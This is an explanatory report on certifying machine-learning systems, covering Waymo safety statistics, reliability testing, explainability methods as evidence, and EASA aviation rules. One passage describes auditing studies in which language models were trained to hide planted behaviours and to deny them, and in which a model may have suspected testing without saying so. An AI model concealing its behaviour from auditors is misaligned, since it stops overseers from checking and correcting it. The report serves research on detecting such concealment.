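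Deaths are much harder to assess. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about 3 crashes in this combined category, against 58 for human drivers. That is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it does not give a death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo is no worse. With one death, supporting that claim would take about 435 million miles at the 2013 rate. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

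Bishop's shortcut is inconclusive because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. If intersection crashes are deadlier, Waymo's injury figures understate its reduction in deaths. They could also overstate it if the software has a rare, catastrophic fault that has not yet appeared.

Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, and its fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give about an 87% chance of showing that they are no worse. At the current pace, the fleet would reach that total in about a year and a half. An advantage of 20% would take more than 50 years to show.

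Waymo describes these figures as a check after the fact, and says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. An assessor who must decide before release does not have these miles as evidence.

### What a software update does to the count

The 3/T bound applies to a system that stays the same, so strictly, the count restarts with every update unless the manufacturer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Sataua (2026), in the Fortune report *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes a related caution from Bryan Reimer of MIT that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the current technology may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles.

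An update meant to correct one fault can introduce another, and retraining can change any part of a network. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the corrected software for a long time without failure.

How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Waymo's fleet covers nearly 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, would have about 3. If the whole fleet received a new version, a week or two of driving would show whether it was still clearly better than human drivers on injuries, but passengers and other road users would be part of the test. Showing the same for deaths would take years of driving with each version, and Waymo will probably replace it long before then.

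Crash counts also miss hazardous driving that causes no collision, as events on California's freeways in 2026 show. After incidents around construction zones in May, Waymo paused its freeway service and made corrections. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred, so none of this would appear in the injury figures. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. The department could act without knowing why the software failed, because it knew what the cars had done and that the earlier corrections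 had not stopped it.

### Evidence from before the test

Testers always know something about how the manufacturer built a system. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine a prior belief, based on the development records, with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that the tests contribute little by themselves, because an assessor with no prior belief who has seen a system run for T hours without a failure should expect only an even chance that it will run for another T hours without one.

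Littlewood and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to only one or two beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Take an assessor who is 90% sure, from the development evidence, that a system practically never fails. In the worst case, the remaining 10% belongs to systems that are only just unacceptable. After T failure-free hours, the confidence that the system meets a target rate λ is

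0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT))

This reaches 95% when T is about 0.75/λ, a quarter of the usual testing. For road deaths, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to about 69 million. For one failure in a billion hours, testing a single unit would still take 85,000 years.

The saving comes entirely from the 90%, which someone has to justify. An assessor who started at 95% would not need any tests. Past success is a weak basis for such confidence. If a company has used a method for ten products and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same, provided it really resembles the others. Learned systems have fewer comparable products. Much of the evidence also comes from the manufacturer, whose optimism would then affect the calculation.

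### Runtime guards

A manufacturer can also leave safety to a separate runtime guard, like the laser scanner in the robot cell, so that the assessor needs to understand only the guard. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of separation in 1993. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind.

Guards also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose that a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one such error in 10,000. If the guard's misses are independent of the controller's errors, the combination fails once in 10 million hours. Testing for that rate directly would take 30 million failure-free hours, while testing the parts separately would take 3,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 trials for the guard.

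The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the controller and the guard fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. Over a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle. Similarly, fog that obscures a camera's view may also degrade the guard's sensor. If the guard missed one in 100 of the situations that defeat the controller, both would fail together once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often as calculated. The 30,000 trials therefore have to come from situations in which the controller fails, which are the hardest to collect.

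A guard also needs a simple way to detect danger and a safe action to take. The robot cell has both, because a laser scanner can react to any object in the zone without recognising it, and a stationary arm is harmless. Both are harder to provide for a car. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards as a way to minimise trust in learned components, but they acknowledge that a car's guard has to perceive other road users, which usually takes machine learning too. They propose reducing the trust placed in that perception by using diverse sensors and narrower operating conditions, but it still has to be assessed. A car also can't always stop safely, for instance in a freeway lane, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

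### The British nuclear approach

In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls for two kinds of evidence about software that protects a reactor. The first, which it calls production excellence, covers recognised design standards, quality assurance and a comprehensive test programme. Even when the development records are good, the Office also expects independent confidence-building, in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished software and review the testing.

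The regulator's predecessor also limited claims about safety-critical software. Its draft guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, said that nobody should assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. Testing can support a claim at that limit, because the 3/T rule requires 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or about seven months of testing if each lasts ten minutes. Shutdown systems suit such tests because they act rarely, so testers can run through centuries' worth of demands. Medicine has a similar advantage when a clinical trial replaces an explanation, because many of the error rates the trial measures are high enough to express in per cent.

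This approach is the most convincing of the three because it does not depend on a single argument or only on the manufacturer's account, but combining the evidence takes judgement. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good development record and a long failure-free test together justify only somewhat more confidence than either alone. The record and the test may also share a flaw, for example if the testers derive their cases from a specification that omits a type of emergency.

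In the nuclear industry, production excellence relies on settled standards that don't exist for learned systems. A driverless car also has no second, separate driving system to compensate for a modest claim about the reliability of the first. Outside experts could audit the training data and run their own tests, but they would need a reliable explanation method to examine the network itself.

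## Explanation methods as certification evidence: what fifteen experts said and what tests of the methods show

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues asked 15 specialists whether explanations of a trained model produced by explainable AI (XAI) methods could serve as evidence in certification. Most thought the methods were useful for finding errors during development but did not expect much more from them, and experiments published in 2026 suggest they were right.

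### The interviews

The researchers held the interviews on Microsoft Teams between January and March 2024, ten in German and five in English. To limit cultural differences, they chose only people who came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Candidates had to know about both AI certification and explanation methods, and to have projects or publications in at least one of the two. Few people qualify, so the researchers approached candidates from their own networks. They rated each participant's expertise in both fields from 0 to 4, and discarded two further interviews because the interviewees knew too little about one of the fields. Two coders developed the analysis categories from the transcripts themselves, starting with three, and settled ambiguous passages in workshops.

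The participants fell into two groups. One expected explanation methods to have little influence on certification, thinking either that other requirements, such as minimum performance figures, would matter more or that explanations of complex systems would be too intricate to be useful. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a technique that finds defects should be part of it even if nobody can quantify the technique's quality. But this group also saw explanations as only a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and wanted human inspectors to stay involved.

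Fresz and colleagues also list how much impact each participant expected explanation methods to have on certification. Three expected a low impact, three low to medium, eight medium, and one medium to high. The sample is small, but it is striking that nobody expected a high impact, because people who work on explanation methods are probably more sympathetic to them than the average assessor.

Almost all the participants doubted that anyone can measure explainability, at least without user studies. This is awkward for regulation, because the EU's AI Act, as the interviewers described it, demands "sufficient" explainability, and companies want to know what counts as sufficient. Two participants thought this was a political question that technical standards bodies are badly placed to answer. One participant wanted manufacturers to avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read directly.

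### Evidence that assessors assume to be correct

Two participants with the top rating for certification expertise made the study's most important observation. They said that assessors check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to a standard's requirements, but assume that the evidence matches the real product and development process, and have no procedure for verifying this.

That claim does not fit all certification. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, expects outsiders to examine the finished software. But the claim does fit the many checklist items that an assessor can tick once a document exists and someone has approved it, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's outdated description of MCAS.

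The assumption is often reasonable for conventional evidence. The test record for the robot cell lists a stopping time of 0.41 seconds for the arm. The tester could have lied or misread the clock, but anyone who doubts the figure can open the door and measure again. An explanation of a classifier's output is harder to check, because it comes from another algorithm with settings that the manufacturer chose, and no instrument shows the classifier's true reasons for comparison. An honest engineer can apply a respected method correctly and still give the assessor a false account of the product. The explanation may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

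Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods. Otherwise, assessors would have to examine how the manufacturer generated each explanation, which would require deep knowledge of AI and of the explanation methods. Without this knowledge, the explanation method would be as opaque to them as the learned system itself.

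Another participant pointed to two assumptions that software testing has long relied on and that learned systems violate. One, the "uniformity hypothesis", is that software treats similar inputs alike, so one test can represent a whole class of them. Someone testing a valve that should open at 2.6 bar tries a few pressures on either side and assumes the valve will behave correctly at the rest. That was never entirely safe, since software's behaviour can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, but a reviewer could at least read the code and find a single comparison with 2.6. With the camera, nobody knows which pictures belong to the same class. A test with a crouching fitter in blue overalls may be little evidence of how the system will respond to one in grey.

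The "competent programmer hypothesis" assumes that a skilled person wrote the code and that this person avoided seemingly random errors. Nobody wrote the classifier's decision rule, so the hypothesis does not apply to it. The participant suggested that manufacturers should at least write down the assumptions behind their models and explanations, which developers of conventional software often failed to do for these two assumptions.

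### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP and LIME are among the most common explanation methods. Both are feature-attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. In their general forms, they change the input and record how the output changes, without using the model's internals. According to Fresz and colleagues, practitioners often choose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they know the criticisms of it.

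Suppose the robot cell's classifier receives an image of a worker in an orange vest. An engineer masks the vest, the rest of the body, or both, and records the classifier's score for "person". The figures here are invented.

| Visible in the picture | Score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Body only | 0.20 |
| Vest only | 0.60 |
| Vest and body | 0.95 |

SHAP builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP adds the parts to the picture in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The vest adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes after the body, so its value is 0.625. The body adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes after the vest, so its value is 0.225. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the masked and the full picture. With 20 parts there would be more than a million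 combinations, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample.

LIME fits a simple formula to the scores for many altered pictures. Here the formula is a starting value plus a weight for each visible part. Pictures closer to the original have more influence on the fit. If the picture with both parts masked has almost no influence, the vest gets a weight of about 0.75 and the body about 0.35.

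Either result would warn the engineer that the classifier depends heavily on vests. But neither figure is the vest's true contribution, because vest and body together raise the score by more than the sum of what each does alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the excess. The result also depends on what the engineer puts in place of the masked parts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) filled the masked patches with zeros for LIME but used 50 other X-rays as the point of comparison for SHAP. Both choices are defensible, and an assessor who sees only the finished picture would not know which one the manufacturer had made.

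### Disagreement, manipulation and faithfulness

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Chapagai and colleagues applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a layer inside the network, to the same X-ray classifiers. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For one of their two networks, the SHAP and Grad-CAM scores agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the second network, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately and Grad-CAM was the outlier. A manufacturer could therefore try several methods and file the most reassuring picture without falsifying anything.

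Fresz and colleagues cite research showing that someone who controls the model, such as a dishonest manufacturer, can obtain almost any explanation they want, even from established methods. An assessor therefore can't treat an explanation the manufacturer supplies as independent confirmation of its claims about the product.

One basic check of faithfulness is to scramble part of the model and see whether the explanation changes. Earlier research found that some heatmaps hardly changed. The Grad-CAM maps in the X-ray study passed, losing nearly all resemblance to the originals when the researchers reset the networks' final layers. The maps therefore depend on what the networks learned, as faithful maps must, but that doesn't mean they reveal the networks' faults.

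Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, set a harder test by comparing models that had learned different things. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third, on none. The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 once the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

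If explanations reveal what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark mainly for the networks that used it. All five tested methods, including a variant of SHAP, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance whichever network they were explaining. The presence of a watermark in the picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut or to ignore it as irrelevant accounted for at most 3%. Networks trained without watermarks produced the strongest highlighting, and a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any information from a network, gave similar pictures.

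This casts doubt on a famous success of explanation methods, in which researchers saw a heatmap highlight a photographer's watermark and concluded that the classifier was using it to recognise horses. The classifier may well have done so, but the heatmap would probably have looked much the same if it had not. The most optimistic of the 15 interviewees trusted explanation methods because of their theoretical guarantees and named Integrated Gradients as the best example, but it did no better than the other four methods tested.

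An assessor might accept an imperfect explanation if it still helped to spot errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do this for two classifiers trained on X-rays from one American hospital. They evaluated 303,768 decisions by each classifier, at that hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers reported were wrong, depending on the classifier and site. A classifier's confidence modestly indicated which findings were wrong, scoring 0.61 to 0.69 on a scale from guessing to perfect. Adding information from the heatmaps never raised the score by more than 0.011.

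In Vietnam, using the heatmap information made the error detector for one network worse. Heatmaps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so a rule calibrated before deployment treated findings that were more likely to be correct as more likely to be wrong. Heatmaps for wrong findings were generally as anatomically plausible as those for correct ones. The study summarised heatmaps in only one way and did not test how radiologists would interpret them, so it doesn't rule out that radiologists could get more from them.

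People can also do worse with a poor explanation than with none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, and those who saw uninformative heatmaps became less accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially that of non-experts. Adding explanations to a certification file can therefore do harm.

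### Finding faults during development

The case for explanation methods is strongest when developers use them to look for faults. Several of the 15 interviewees had done so. One found errors in an image application, another found a bias in a text application, and a third discovered groups in the data that subject specialists considered sensible. Some attempts failed, mostly because the explanations were too complex for their users or the methods handled measurements over time poorly.

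Ordinary tests miss such faults when the test data share the flaws of the training data, as they often do, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). In the robot cell, a SHAP value of 0.625 for the vest might still reveal the problem. The engineer can then test the system on photographs of workers without vests. A misleading explanation does little harm here, because it wastes only an afternoon of the engineer's time.

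Some standards already use this. Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard about hazards that arise without any component failing, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts. A manufacturer can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in its validation, though given the watermark results, a pass would be much weaker evidence than a fail. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanations could become a route to certification by giving regulators an audit trail that shows whether a model's reasoning agrees with known physics and engineering limits.

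### A ventilator model with a partial safety case

The most detailed worked example comes from medicine. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

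The team first compared six kinds of model. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923 on the scale from guessing to perfect, against 0.827 for logistic regression, which people can interpret directly. They chose the network even though they would have to explain it afterwards, a choice that remains disputed in medicine. They then used explanation methods for three purposes.

The team had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal, since doctors might have removed it too early. They trained one network with this 48-hour group and one without, and picked a patient about whom the two disagreed. The network trained with the 48-hour group wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example pushed a prediction up or down. Three of the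 15 most harmful examples came from the 48-hour group, and the team left the whole group out. The evidence for this decision is thin, because it comes from one test patient, and three out of 15 means little unless we know how common such cases were in the training data.

Next they ranked the model's 25 inputs by importance, averaged over all the data. Sedation level, the share of oxygen in the supplied air and the ventilator mode ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. This agreed with the medical literature and with the clinicians they consulted. The check was worth making because a ranking led by ethnicity would have been a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a plausible heatmap is, although the watermark experiment used images and its result may not apply to a table of measurements.

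Finally, Jia and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction for one 78-year-old patient. At least five inputs had to change, which suggests that the prediction didn't depend on a single reading. They state that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust.

They arranged these results in a partial safety case with six items of evidence. Explanation methods supply three of the items, and two more give the reasons for choosing those methods. An assessor can therefore challenge the choice of method separately from the result, which partly addresses the interviewees' worry about unchecked evidence. The team did not develop the branches on data quality and software correctness, and concluded that explanations are valuable but cannot establish safety by themselves. Approval would often require clinical trials as well.

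### Whether explanations help someone find faults

In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward says that users, such as a pilot reacting to a warning, mostly need explanations of single decisions, while developers need an explanation of the whole model so that they can predict when it will go wrong. An assessor's task is closer to the developer's, so the most useful experiments test whether explanations help someone find a fault or predict behaviour.

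One of the best results comes from a test in which researchers hid the position of the player's ship from an AI agent that played Space Invaders, and asked non-experts to identify the flaw. Explanations that showed how the agent would act in altered scenes raised the success rate from 57% to 90%, according to a summary by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They propose scoring each explanation method by how well a faulty agent performs after someone has used the method to repair it, but have not yet run the comparison.

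Several interviewees put their hopes in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's actual computations instead of observing its inputs and outputs. Most recent tests of such tools use language models, with AI agents as the assessors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An agent then made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each of 13 sets of tools, and had ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts and needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that did use the internals raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to investigate, but made little difference on harder ones, and one cut the overall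 rate to 22.3%.

*Pando* (2026) compares internal tools with simply questioning the model, on the same budget. When a model explained its own behaviour truthfully, questioning did at least as well as every internal tool. An auditor can't count on truthful answers, but Rachum and colleagues report that, overall, most internal tools failed to beat questioning.

Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, because the extra training used to plant them leaves unusual traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected thousands of such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit would change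 the model's behaviour, with and without help from three tools that read the model's internal activity.

None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 predictions about one model, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every configuration, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The researchers had helped to develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome. They did not test methods that trace or intervene in connections inside the network, which might do better.

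The finding matters for products already in use. Anthropic has applied such tools to questions that nobody can check any other way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. It mostly hedged its conclusions. The tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to give them little weight on questions that can't be checked. Asking the model may not help either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted it just as well, so the models showed no sign of special insight into themselves.

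Their edited prompts are more promising as evidence than the tools. The explanation "the parameter names cause the error" also predicts what will happen when someone changes the names, so an assessor can test it without trusting whoever proposed it. When the researchers had an agent redo the edits from a written description, about 90% of the results held up. A manufacturer that claims its robot camera recognises people by their shape could likewise submit a test with workers in and out of vests for the assessor to repeat. The assessor then need not assume that the explanation is correct, but the test covers only the causes that someone thought to try.

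## Neural networks in aircraft: Europe's proposed rules for learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built its proposed rules around how a manufacturer develops a neural network, because neither tests nor explanation methods can justify approving a trained network on their own. Both are parts of the development process under the proposal, which extends the method aviation already uses for conventional software.

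### What DO-178C requires

EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that airborne software complies with their rules. It consists mainly of objectives the manufacturer must satisfy, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | What the tests must execute |
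|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the check, though both may work for the same company.

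At levels A to C, the manufacturer must show the same traceability as in the robot cell. It derives tests from the requirements, then measures which parts of the code the tests executed (structural coverage). If a line never ran, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. For the rule "if either door contact reads open, stop the arm", level A tests must show that each contact can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: both contacts closed, only the first open, and only the second open.

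Engineers can learn almost nothing about a neural network from structural coverage. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the results, in loops that run in full for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage. The figure would be the same if the parameters were random numbers. DO-178C is still useful for checking that the program finishes on time, stays within its memory and does the arithmetic correctly.

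### From a concept paper to proposed rules

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, set out in a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. It defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the manufacturer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to data it was not trained on, and be robust to disturbances.

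EASA applies the concept paper, which is not law, to individual projects by agreeing with a manufacturer on special conditions for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In an overview of its AI work for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) mentioned no approved product.

On 10 November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first step towards binding requirements. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications are generic, and a second proposal is to connect them to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.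 EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, so this is a large job. The September overview covers only the first proposal.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated systems. The agency is thus still exploring the more difficult techniques while it turns its guidance on simpler ones into rules.

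### What depends on AI level and criticality

EASA sorts applications by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with either remote human monitoring or none.

Criticality is rated separately from a system's level, using the same letters as DO-178C. A Level 1 system that advises a pilot can be more critical than a Level 2 system that acts alone on a harmless task.

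Every manufacturer has to complete the full initial analysis of the system's purpose, safety, security and ethics. EASA scales most of the remaining work by AI level and criticality. For instance, it expects manufacturers to meet stricter data requirements at higher assurance levels, and to take stricter measures against crews losing their skills when crews work more closely with the system.

The most important limit is on how critical a learned component can be. EASA will at first accept none at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D, because methods for several of the requirements are less mature. A manufacturer also may not assign a learned component a lower level on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system.

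These limits are sensible, but they depend on the hazard analysis. If a learned function's malfunction were rated "hazardous", as Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction, the function would normally belong at level B, and EASA would refuse it. If the manufacturer rated the same failure one step lower, the function would qualify. The assessor therefore has to check the assumptions behind the rating before relying on the limit.

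### The stages and their records

EASA developed much of this process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Their second joint project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used the example of a neural network that detects other aircraft visually. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Staff from EASA and Daedalean wrote the report together. The collaboration gave EASA access to engineers who had built such a system, but Daedalean hopes for EASA's approval, which is a reason to want outside review of the method too.

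Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. The first half ends with a trained model that works on the developer's computers, and the second half ends with the same model working in the aircraft. The following table matches the project's stages with the records EASA wants. The last column gives invented examples for a detector that shows traffic to a pilot.

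| Stage | Record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan for the learning aspects of certification | Methods proposed for each EASA objective |
| Operating domain | List of parameters and their ranges | Daylight; visibility over 5 km; other aircraft 0.5 to 3 km away |
| Requirements | Numbered requirements for the learned component | Detect 95% of light aircraft within 2 km; warn the pilot if the camera is blinded |
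| Data requirements | Data quality requirements | Known flight and camera for every image; training and test images from different flights |
| Data management and verification | Data sets and verification report | Too few images with a low sun; 40 more flights needed |
| Training | Training settings, model versions and results | Version 31 chosen on the validation data |
| Model verification | Test report with generalisation bound and failure cases | Misses white aircraft against bright cloud |
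| Implementation | Description of every conversion, with evidence that behaviour survived it | Parameters rounded from 32 bits to 8; detection rate down 0.1 points |
| Integration | Results on the aircraft's own hardware | Slowest image processed in 70 milliseconds |
| Independent data and learning verification | Report on whether the data met the requirements and were used correctly | No test flight found in the training set |

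The operating domain replaces part of the written specification that a learned system lacks. EASA distinguishes the domain of the whole system from that of the learned component. The component's domain needs extra parameters, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and it can cover a narrower range of conditions than the system's. For example, the detector might work only in good visibility on an aircraft certified to fly in worse, so the crew would need a warning when they should stop relying on it.

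EASA also wants evidence that the data leave no gaps in this domain. It suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data each one contains. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses the limits of this approach. Two parameters with ten intervals each produce 100 boxes, but ten parameters produce ten billion, far more than any flight campaign could fill. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that many of the boxes are impossible or don't matter, and this argument probably deserves more of an assessor's time than the number of images.

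EASA bases its data requirements on an existing aviation standard, ED-76A, and adds items specific to learning. The manufacturer must know where each piece of data came from, how people labelled it and how independent the training, validation and test sets are. Training uses the validation set repeatedly to choose between candidate models, but it must not use the test set for this. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on the test set only under careful control, since otherwise the statistical guarantees fail.

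A manufacturer that wants credit for its training software has to qualify it as a tool. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred course is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to verify the finished model, which stays fixed in service. Every later change to the aircraft hardware or development tools needs an impact analysis.

Neural networks are trained on powerful computers, but aircraft have limited memory and processing power, so engineers may have to compress a network before installing it. Using a different compiler or chip can also change its results slightly. A test report for the original model is therefore evidence about the installed one only if the manufacturer shows that the conversion preserved the network's behaviour. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which presents a hardware design for running neural networks,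 treats this as a certification requirement, along with predictable timing and traceability.

Traceability remains, but in a different form. An assessor can trace an installed model back through its conversion and training run to the data, and from the data to the operating domain. This shows how the model was produced, but an assessor can follow every step without understanding how the model works.

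### The generalisation bound

EASA requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a limit on how far a network's error rate on new data can differ from the rate on the data used to measure it. The simplest one follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963. If the manufacturer tests a finished network on n independent samples and accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the gap between the measured and the true error rate is at most

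√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With a million samples and a one-in-a-million chance (δ) of being wrong, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5. Dividing this by two million and taking the square root gives 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points. If the detector missed 3% of the aircraft in the test images, its true miss rate would almost certainly lie between 2.73% and 3.27%.

If the camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a gap of 0.27 percentage points allows up to 97 more wrong images per hour than the test predicted. That gap would be excellent for many products, but the usual limit for a large aircraft is one major failure, the worst that level C allows, per 100,000 flight hours. Reducing the gap tenfold requires a hundred times as many samples, so reducing it to one in 100,000 per image would require about 73 billion images, or 230 years of continuous video.

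Better formulas narrow the gap somewhat. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the errors vary as much as possible, and a calculation that instead uses a measured error rate of 1% reduces the gap to about 0.05 percentage points. If the network made no errors in a million samples, which is rare for networks that interpret camera images, the reasoning behind the 3/T bound would limit the true rate to 14 in a million at the same confidence.

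Assuming that the images are independent is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. A million images at ten per second is 28 hours of video, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. If they came from 1,000 encounters with other aircraft, it would be safer to use the number of encounters as the sample size, which would increase the guaranteed gap to 8.5 points. The bound also holds only if the test flights represent the flights on which people will use the detector, and collecting more data in unrepresentative places cannot ensure this.

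The calculation requires a separate test set. If the manufacturer measured the error on the training data instead, the formula would have to cover every network that training could have produced. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters and a million training samples, the same method gives a gap of 333 percentage points, which is useless because error rates cannot exceed 100%. Using the test set to choose among a thousand finished models raises the gap only from 0.27 to 0.33 percentage points, provided that the engineers fixed the thousand before seeing any results.

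Mathematical proof avoids sampling, but so far it suits networks that take a few numbers as input, not ones that process images. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Engineers can write down those properties exactly because the inputs are numbers such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show an aircraft.

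### From single images to aviation targets

In the Daedalean project, Cima and colleagues treat the network's bound as one input to a safety assessment of the whole system, and they add other components around the network instead of trying to close this gap with more test data.

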